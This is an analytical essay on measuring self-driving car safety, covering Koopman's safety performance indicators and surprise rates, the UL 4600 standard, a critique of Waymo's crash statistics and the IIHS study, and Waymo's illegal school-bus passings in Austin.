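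A violation need not stop any individual car. Koopman and Kane give the example of a safety case that allows one incident per 100 million kilometers. A single incident may be the one that the safety case allows, so analysts have to look at the whole fleet. If the true rate equals the allowed rate, a fleet that has driven 20 million kilometers has an 18% chance of at least one incident, but less than a 2% chance of two or more. One incident is therefore weak evidence against the claim, and two are strong evidence. SPIs are most useful for measuring common events, because for very rare ones they suffer from the same shortage of data as counts of deaths.

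### Faults that backups hide

The broadest SPIs count events that involve the whole car. Some, such as collisions and injuries, are lagging metrics. Near misses and traffic violations, such as driving past a stopped school bus, can also be observed only once the car is driving, but they can come before harm. Koopman calls it "a pretty good bet" that a car with a great many of them will eventually do something worse.

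Other SPIs test the assumptions inside the safety case. Edge Case Research (2020), the company Koopman co-founded, asked in its slides on UL 4600 whether those assumptions are true and whether data from the road look as expected. In Koopman's example, designers expect the car's internal network to lose one data packet in a million to detected errors. If it is losing one in ten, some errors are probably also going undetected. Similarly, a hazard that the designers expected to strike one vehicle in the fleet every hundred years may be striking one every day.

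Backups make designers' wrong assumptions hard to notice. Koopman describes a car with two computers, either of which can run it alone. The designers assume that each computer fails once a year, but one is failing every ten minutes. The other always takes over, so a person could ride in the car all day without noticing the failures.

A rough calculation shows how much can be at stake if both computers are that bad. Suppose that they fail independently, each at a rate *r*, and take a time *t* to recover. Between them they fail 2*r* times per unit of time, and the chance that the other computer is down at that moment is about *rt*, so

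rate at which both are down = 2*r* × *rt* = 2*r*²*t*

If each computer fails once a year and takes a minute to recover (a figure assumed for illustration), both are down together about four times in a million years. If each fails every ten minutes, both are down together about once every 50 minutes. If they fail that often but recover in one second, both are down together about once every 50 hours, which a day's test drive could easily miss. An SPI that counted each computer's failures separately would reveal the problem within the first hour.

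Redundant sensors hide faults in the same way. Suppose a car has three kinds of sensor and accepts whatever two of them agree on. If each independently misses 1% of pedestrians, then out of 1,000 pedestrians, exactly one sensor misses about 29, and the vote is wrong for about 0.3. If one sensor deteriorates until it misses 10%, the single misses rise to about 116, but the wrong votes rise only to about 2. Someone watching the car's overall performance might wait a long time to be sure anything had changed, but the disagreements between sensors would show it quickly.

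This method also tests whether the sensors fail independently. If two of them often miss the same pedestrian, the designers' calculation was too optimistic. But when all three miss a pedestrian, the log contains no disagreement to count.

A car can also crash into an object it has detected. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a robotaxi that crashed into the back half of an articulated bus it was following. The car had detected the back half, but its tracking system ignored it in favor of the front. An SPI for missed detections might not have registered the problem, so the company would have needed one for objects that the car detects and then ignores.

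Finally, a safety case usually relies on fallbacks, such as pulling over when something breaks. Koopman would measure how often the car needs them and how often they work. If designers assume a fallback works 99% of the time but it actually works 90% of the time, it fails ten times as often as they planned. If the car also needs it twice as often as they expected, there are 20 times as many failures.

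### Counting surprises

The closest substitute for the disengagement rate is what Koopman calls the surprise arrival rate. A surprise is something the designers did not know they had to handle. He distinguishes it from an ordinary software bug, where they knew what the car should do but failed to make it do so. In one of his examples, a perception system was trained on images from cool weather, when nobody wears shorts. It learned to classify a brown or tan stalk with green on top as a tree or bush, so in summer it could misclassify a person in shorts and a green shirt.

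Koopman's idea of counting surprises comes from software reliability growth models, which Zhao and colleagues applied to disengagements. Engineers have used these models for more than 40 years to decide when to release a program. They count new bugs, and when weekly testing finds almost none, further testing is no longer worth much.

After an engineer sorts disengagements by cause, only those caused by a gap in the requirements count as surprises. Suppose a company has 100 disengagements in one month, 60 from driver caution, 30 from bugs and 10 from surprises. The next month, over the same distance and similar roads, it has 150, of which only 5 are surprises. The disengagement rate has risen by 50%, but the surprise rate has halved. Surprises can also occur without a disengagement. For example, if the car keeps detecting "pedestrians" crossing the road at 20 miles per hour, it is probably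 misclassifying people on rental scooters that are new to the town.

The surprise rate also corrects a weakness of coverage metrics, which include only the situations a company already knows about. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of rare situation and a car meets each once in 10 million miles, so that it meets one of them every 10,000 miles. In a million miles of testing, the company finds about 95 different kinds and fixes how the car handles each one. It has now covered all the rare situations it knows about, but about 905 kinds remain, and the car still meets one about every 11,000 miles. Koopman thinks the real world has an almost endless supply of such situations, which are individually rare but collectively common.

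How low the rate of surprises must be depends on the size of the fleet. After 10,000 hours of driving without a surprise, the 3/*n* rule gives 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than one per 3,300 hours. At that rate, 1,000 cars driving ten hours a day would meet about three surprises a day. Most might be harmless, but Koopman also wants evidence that the car usually recognizes a surprise and responds safely. Without that evidence, the rate of surprises does not give the rate of accidents. Zhao and colleagues raised the same objection to forecasts of disengagements.

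### Who sets the thresholds

The main objection to SPIs is that they depend on a safety case that each company writes itself. Underwriters Laboratories, which publishes UL 4600, states that the standard sets no pass/fail criteria for safety and no acceptable level of risk. Koopman and Widen acknowledge that the standard's definitions give latitude to whoever writes the safety case. "Safe" means having acceptable risk as the safety case defines it, and "acceptable" means sufficient to achieve the overall risk that the safety case sets. A company could satisfy every SPI by choosing lenient thresholds.

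A safety case could also leave something out. Koopman and Kane write that anything missing from the safety case is "by definition not related to safety". This definition keeps the terminology consistent but is a weakness in practice. Koopman and Widen report that San Francisco's fire department recorded 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with its work. None definitively harmed a person, and a safety case that covered only collisions might have contained no claim that these incidents could falsify. UL 4600 is meant to prevent such gaps with long lists of things to consider, including lightning striking a moving car and black tire treads lying on a freshly paved road.

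The standard also requires an independent assessor, but this protection is limited. According to Koopman's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* (2021), the assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable, while experts within the development team assess its technical substance. The assessor may be a company employee, though Koopman encourages companies to use an outside firm. In *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* (Mobility Engineering, 2020), he said that when the assessor signs off, "the only people that know about it are the people in the room".

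Koopman has called for more transparency from the industry, but the standard does not require the company to publish its safety case. Outsiders may therefore never see an SPI or its threshold. People who accept his criticism of miles driven and disengagement counts have little to use instead, unless they work for the company or regulate it.

Even if companies published their SPIs, most would not be comparable. A 1% miss rate means something different in each car, which is why the threshold is tied to a safety case. Measures of what the whole car does, such as breaking traffic rules or passing too close to cyclists, would be easier to compare between companies if they all measured them the same way.

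The pressures that distorted disengagement reports can also distort SPIs. A manager who wants a better surprise rate can classify doubtful cases as bugs. A car can improve its clearance from cyclists by braking abruptly behind them, which shifts some of the risk to the following car. Written thresholds help a little, because a company that loosens one after a violation has to change its safety case, and a careful assessor could ask why.

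### SPIs in use

The *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* (2026) from Motional, a robotaxi developer backed by Hyundai, describes routine use of SPIs. The company monitors leading and lagging indicators for its operations, organization, product and workplace. When an indicator crosses its threshold, staff judge whether the risk has risen and, where appropriate, record it in a central register for someone to address. Motional also uses road tests to check whether "the rate of unknown hazardous scenarios is sufficiently low", a measure very close to Koopman's surprise arrival rate.

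But Motional's account of this monitoring gives no individual indicator, threshold or result. It instead reports more than 2 million autonomous miles without an at-fault incident. By the 3/*n* rule, this record excludes only rates above one such incident per 670,000 miles, and the count depends on the company's judgment of fault.

Regulators have adopted more of the framework than of the indicators. On June 24, 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless vehicles, as Connected Automated Driving reported in *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation's approach is close to Koopman's. Manufacturers must present a safety case and, as UN News (2026) reported, monitor and report how their vehicles perform after deployment. Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts relied on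 these requirements more than on strict pass/fail tests, according to meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* regulation.

SPIs have a weaker place in the UN system. A working paper listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* proposes adding sources on SPIs to the guidance that accompanies the rules. These sources include a 2021 best practice on safety metrics from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, and a standard that defines common measures of driving performance. Shared definitions would make comparison easier, but manufacturers would not have to use them because the guidance explains the rules without adding obligations.

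Correa Jullian, D'Agostino and colleagues (2026) extend the approach to trucks in *Automated Vehicle Safety*. They first identify how interactions between automated trucks and their safety drivers or remote operators can go wrong, then derive metrics from those hazards. This guards against measuring whatever is easy, a practice that worries Koopman. Examples on UC Davis' *Safety Metrics* page include how often takeovers succeed and how often alerts go unacknowledged.

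California's new hard-braking reports are a leading metric with an exact definition that is the same for every company that tests with safety drivers, so they avoid several of the objections to SPIs. But they are not an SPI by Koopman and Kane's definition, because the rule sets how hard a car must brake for an event to count, not how many events are too many, and a higher number would not disprove any claim about safety. Since the DMV also receives collision reports from these companies, it could eventually check whether fleets that brake hard more often also crash more often, after allowing for differences in roads and traffic. This would test the link that Koopman says every leading metric needs.

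## Judging Waymo's published crash statistics

Waymo's published crash statistics are lagging metrics. Waymo reports that through June 2026 its driverless cars had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It also reports 82% fewer crashes that deployed an airbag and 82% fewer that injured anyone.

### From percentages to counts

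Waymo also expresses the 95% as 55 fewer crashes. If *E* is the number that human drivers would have had, then

0.948 × *E* = 55

*E* ≈ 58

so Waymo's cars had about 3. The same calculation works for the other figures.

| Type of crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
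| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |

The largest reduction, 95% for crashes with a serious injury or worse, is based on the fewest crashes, only 3. The 95% confidence interval around that count runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could be anywhere from 85% to 99%. Waymo counts a crash as serious only when a police report confirms it, and marks the severity as unknown until it obtains the report. Three more confirmed cases would lower the reduction to 90%. Reclassifying a few crashes would barely change the airbag and injury figures.

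### How Waymo builds the benchmark

Waymo takes its crash data from the reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, under a 2021 order. Anyone can download Waymo's list of crashes and match it to the federal records.

Waymo builds its human benchmark from police-reported crashes in the counties where it operates. It counts the passenger vehicles that crashed on surface streets and divides that number by the miles all passenger vehicles drove on those streets. It then gives more weight to the neighborhoods where its own cars drive most, since dense areas have more crashes per mile.

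Waymo also adjusts its benchmark for injury crashes, because people do not report all of them. NHTSA estimates that 32% are not reported to police, so Waymo in effect divides the reported rate by 0.68, which raises it from about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles to the published benchmark of 3.77. Without this correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries, although people probably fail to report some of those too.

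The benchmark does not account for some factors, such as time of day. Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust for this because the mileage data are annual averages.

### Old cars and drunk drivers

In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman grants that the industry has made some progress toward balanced comparisons. But he thinks it is unfair to compare a new robotaxi full of safety features with a population that includes drunk drivers, teenagers and 20-year-old cars.

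Insurance claims provide the best available answer to the objection that Waymo's cars are newer than average. Waymo and the reinsurance company Swiss Re compared claims over 25.3 million driverless miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars overall. Compared with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Since Waymo's injury claim rate was 8% of the overall rate and 10% of the rate for newer cars, the rate for newer cars was only about a fifth lower than the overall rate, which is far too little to explain Waymo's advantage.

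However, the counts are small. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* reports 2 injury claims, both still pending, where human drivers would have had about 26. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) notes that an earlier Swiss Re comparison relied on estimates of how far insured people drive. But those estimates would have to be off by a factor of ten to cancel a 90% reduction.

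Newer cars can still have drunk drivers. Waymo says it cannot calculate a crash rate for sober drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive. But if impaired and distracted drivers caused half of all injury crashes while driving hardly any of the miles, removing them would halve the benchmark, and Waymo's rate would still be 64% below that halved benchmark.

### Fault

Koopman objects when companies count only the crashes their cars caused, whether those crashes injured or killed people. He would ask instead whether the car could reasonably have avoided the crash. If another driver runs a red light and the robotaxi has time to see this and stop but doesn't, he counts that as the robotaxi's failure.

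Waymo's main comparison includes crashes regardless of fault, so this objection does not affect the figures in the table. It does affect the Swiss Re comparison, because insurers generally pay liability claims only when their customer was responsible.

Koopman's question also applies to the crash reviews by Timothy Lee, the journalist who writes Understanding AI. Lee read Waymo's reports of 38 crashes from July 2024 through February 2025 that involved an airbag or an alleged injury. He judged Waymo clearly at fault in one, in which a Waymo pushed a plastic crate into the path of a scooter. Fault was unclear in three more, and in 16 the Waymo was not moving. Koopman would probably want to re-examine three crashes that Lee did not blame on Waymo, in which passengers opened a door into a passing car or bicycle, because a different stopping place might have prevented them.

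### Empty cars

An empty car has nobody in it to hurt. Koopman told Zipper that Waymo's cars in California are empty for about half their miles and carry one person for the rest, while a taxi always has a driver and carries a passenger half the time. The average number of people aboard is

Waymo: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

taxi: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5

He would therefore expect a robotaxi to harm its occupants a third as much as a taxi does, even if it drove no better.

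The arithmetic is right, but Waymo's injury figures also include people outside its cars. A crash between a taxi and another car, each carrying 1.5 people on average, puts 3 people at risk. Replacing the taxi with a Waymo carrying 0.5 people on average lowers that to 2, a reduction of one third rather than two thirds. An empty car hurts a pedestrian as badly as a full one, so empty miles cannot explain why Waymo had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians instead of 93. They also cannot explain the airbag figure, because a Waymo's airbags deploy even when it is empty.

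### The insurance institute's check

In January 2026 Henry Liu of the University of Michigan told Zipper that he had not seen an unbiased, transparent analysis of self-driving safety. Six months later the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US auto insurers, released one. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) used federal crash reports from July 2021 through December 2024.

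The researchers removed the self-driving crashes that people would not have reported, rather than estimating how many crashes people fail to report. They read the description of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police, ignoring the cost of the car's sensors. They judged that a reasonable person might have reported 159 of the 736 crashes on public roads. Waymo's cars accounted for 89 of these 159 crashes, 64 of them with no human driver.

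Those 64 crashes happened over about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure.

| Area | Waymo crashes | Difference from human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 71% lower |
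| Austin | 2 | 3% higher |

The Austin result means almost nothing, since human drivers would have had only 1.9 crashes over the same distance. The human crash rate for San Francisco covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo drove mostly in the dense city itself. The police data there may also leave out many minor crashes, since 53% of the human crashes around San Francisco involved an injury, compared with 29% in Phoenix, where the damage threshold for a report is lower. For injury crashes alone, Waymo's rate in San Francisco was about 76% lower than the human rate.

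The study also helps with two of the doubts above. Other drivers rear-ended Waymos 40% less often per mile than they rear-ended each other, which is some evidence against the suspicion that robotaxis brake in ways that surprise the drivers behind them. With 13 such crashes, though, the difference could be chance. Teoh and colleagues also found that 31 of the 64 Waymos that crashed were empty. Of those 31 crashes, 25 caused only property damage, compared with 18 of the 33 crashes with people aboard. If the empty cars had carried people and their crashes had caused injuries as often as the others did, Waymo would have had roughly 38% more injury crashes. Its injury crash rate would then have been 74% below the human rate instead of 81%.

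The check's judgments are more independent than its data, because Waymo supplied both the mileage and the crash descriptions. Teoh and Kidd had also worked with Waymo researchers earlier to write a checklist for such studies. The study period covers less than a fifth of the miles Waymo has now driven.

The researchers were much less happy with the federal reporting system. They had to reduce 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents, and companies had blacked out some descriptions entirely. The order does not require companies to report mileage, so nobody outside Cruise could calculate a crash rate from its 41 driverless crashes. Teoh and colleagues want monthly mileage by location, one main record per crash and the injury scale that police use. They say that without these changes, reading every description will become unworkable as fleets grow. According to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind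 spot* (2026), Waymo supports fuller reporting.

### The case that Waymo is already safer

Before the IIHS study appeared, the journalist Kelsey Piper, whose wife works at Google, had argued that the question was settled. In The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, Piper accuses Zipper of creating doubt by treating all robotaxis alike, when cities have to decide about Waymo in particular and Waymo has the data. Deaths are too rare to judge by, so Piper uses the standard method for rare outcomes and looks at more common ones. Piper argues that cars that hit far fewer pedestrians and set off far fewer airbags will very probably kill fewer people too.

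Lee told Piper that nothing obvious was missing from the crash data Waymo releases. He agreed that the analysis would be more credible if someone else did it, but said "no one else has picked up the baton."

The table tests this case by resolving every doubt against Waymo. It starts with the published reductions and applies the adjustments cumulatively. The halving for impaired drivers is an assumption, and it is harsh on Waymo because sober drivers, like Waymos, still get hit by drunk drivers.

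| Adjustment, added to those above it | Any injury | Airbag | Pedestrian injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 82% | 93% |
| No correction for unreported crashes | 74% | 82% | 89% |
| Newer cars only (benchmark a fifth lower) | 67% | 77% | 86% |
| No impaired or distracted drivers (benchmark halved) | 34% | 54% | 72% |
| People in every Waymo (38% more injury crashes) | 9% | 54% | 72% |

The reduction in injury crashes nearly disappears, but the reductions in airbag and pedestrian crashes remain large. Piper and Lee therefore seem right about non-fatal crashes on the surface streets where Waymo has driven. Koopman still calls Waymo's claims overstated, and his criticism is reasonable when it comes to deaths. But his objections to the benchmark are not enough to overturn the airbag and pedestrian results.

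### When a good average is not enough

Koopman also argues that a positive risk balance, the usual standard for a self-driving fleet, is only a minimum. A fleet meets this standard if it causes no more harm overall than comparable human driving. His argument would hold even if all of Waymo's figures were correct.

Koopman asks readers to imagine that every car in the US became autonomous tomorrow and that road deaths fell from about 40,000 a year to 10,000. In this scenario, all 10,000 victims are children in marked school crosswalks, killed by speeding robotaxis that have just run red lights. He does not expect this to happen, but he doubts that anyone would consider it a success, as it clearly would be if safety required only a positive risk balance.

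He calls such a pattern a risk hot spot, meaning a set of incidents that share a cause, a behavior or a type of victim. Other examples are robotaxis driving into floodwater or blocking fire trucks. A hot spot can also shift risk from one group to another. If robotaxi passengers never died but pedestrian deaths tripled from the 7,522 recorded in 2022, total deaths would still be far below 40,000, and people who could not afford a robotaxi would bear the harm.

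The thought experiment shows that people would be outraged, but it doesn't quite show that 40,000 deaths would be better. It is more persuasive as a point about avoidable deaths. When 10,000 deaths share one cause, the company knows what to fix, so the relevant alternative is a fleet that stops at red lights rather than a return to human drivers.

Koopman does not want to fold these concerns into a single weighted score. With a score, a company could use the deaths it prevents among passengers to pay for running red lights. He borrows an idea from the economist Herbert Simon, called satisficing, in which a solution must be good enough on every requirement but need not be the best on any. Besides a positive risk balance, his thresholds include:

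- avoiding crashes as well as a competent commercial driver would
- no substantial increase in risk for any identifiable group of road users
- no unresolved defect of the kind that leads to a recall
- obeying traffic rules unless there is a good reason not to
- no behavior that could cost a human driver their license
- no increase in the harm that the whole transport system does per person

A fleet that fails any of these criteria is not acceptably safe, however well it does on the others. If it meets them all, Koopman sees no reason to restrict it for being imperfect.

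On the last threshold, Waymo replies that it would have to increase total driving by more than 80% to cause more crashes overall. This understates its case, because with 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, it would have to drive about 5.6 miles for every human-driven mile it replaced. Koopman's worry makes more sense for passengers who would otherwise have taken a bus or train, which are safer than cars.

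Thresholds do not remove trade-offs, since someone still has to decide how strict each one should be. They can also produce false alarms. If a fleet is no worse than human drivers for any of 20 groups, and each group's test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance of at least one. A possible example is in the IIHS study, where Waymo's rate of crashes involving cyclists was 19% above the human rate, based on three crashes. In Waymo's larger data set, its cars had 9 crashes that injured cyclists, where human drivers would have had 65.

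### School buses in Austin

Identifying the most serious hot spot in Waymo's record takes almost no statistics. US drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On September 22, 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta drove past one, and NHTSA opened an investigation the next month. Given how many miles the fleet was driving, the agency thought similar incidents had probably happened before.

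The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 illegal school-bus passings by Waymo vehicles, including one in which a Waymo stopped and then drove on while a student was still crossing. According to Government Technology, five of them came after Waymo had assured the district in a November 5 letter that software updates were in place. Waymo finished installing the fix on November 17, but the Washington Times (2025) reported that Austin officials knew of at least three incidents after that date. CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas* describes one on December 1, which brought the total to at least 20.

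Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles that December. The recall report published by NHTSA indicates that the software had prioritized keeping out of other vehicles' way over staying stopped for the bus. This is a small example of the trade-off that Koopman wants to use thresholds to prevent.

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall's fix was adequate. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes the agency as saying that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after November 17, 2025. NHTSA has not published the total, but Austin had recorded 14 incidents before November 5. If the agency counted all of those, at least 15 must have happened after the fix.

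The fix may still have helped. Waymo's fleet drove far more in the following months, so the number of violations could rise while the rate per mile fell. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that Waymo says it has had no school bus citation since March 2026. That is encouraging, though a car can illegally pass a bus without anyone issuing a citation.

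Waymo believed that the November update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Checking this would require comparing violations per stopped bus for Waymo's cars and for human drivers on the same routes. A total of 20 violations sounds terrible for one driver, and the fleet is in a sense one driver, since every car runs the same software. But the fleet drives more than four human lifetimes' worth every week, by Waymo (2026)'s own comparison. Koopman admits it is hard to say how license points should work in such a case.

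These violations affect the crash statistics only if the car hits something, so Waymo could illegally pass a bus every day without changing its 95% figure. It would fail Koopman's threshold for traffic rules, and also the one for unresolved defects if NHTSA finds that the fix was inadequate.

### Whether waiting costs lives

A reader of Koopman's newsletter objected that if self-driving cars are much safer overall but worse in a few rare situations, holding them back over those situations could lead to more deaths. The reader added that most people break traffic rules every day. Waymo also argues against waiting, citing a RAND model in which deploying cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting for better ones. Waymo estimates that its fleet prevents about 13 injury crashes a week.

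Koopman answered that it will be years before anyone knows how overall safety turns out at scale. Until then, he expects people to compare robotaxis with human drivers one incident at a time. He concedes that this may not be best on purely utilitarian grounds, but says "this is what society will demand in practice."

Koopman's prediction about the public is plausible, but it is a weak reply to the objection because he doesn't explain why society would be right, and the evidence on injuries is already better than he acknowledges.

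A stronger reply is that the choice is rarely between running the whole fleet and running none of it. The Austin school district asked Waymo only to stop driving while students were arriving and leaving, and Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked the company on NHTSA's behalf whether it would. Waymo's figures allow a rough estimate of how many more injury crashes this would have caused. In Austin its cars have 0.52 injury crashes per million miles, against a human benchmark of 3.25, so moving about 370,000 miles to human drivers would cause one extra injury crash. Waymo averaged about 260,000 miles a week there from January 2025 through June 2026. If a fifth of those miles fell within the school hours, the pause would have added one injury crash about every seven weeks. A city could reasonably accept that for a few months while Waymo fixed its software.
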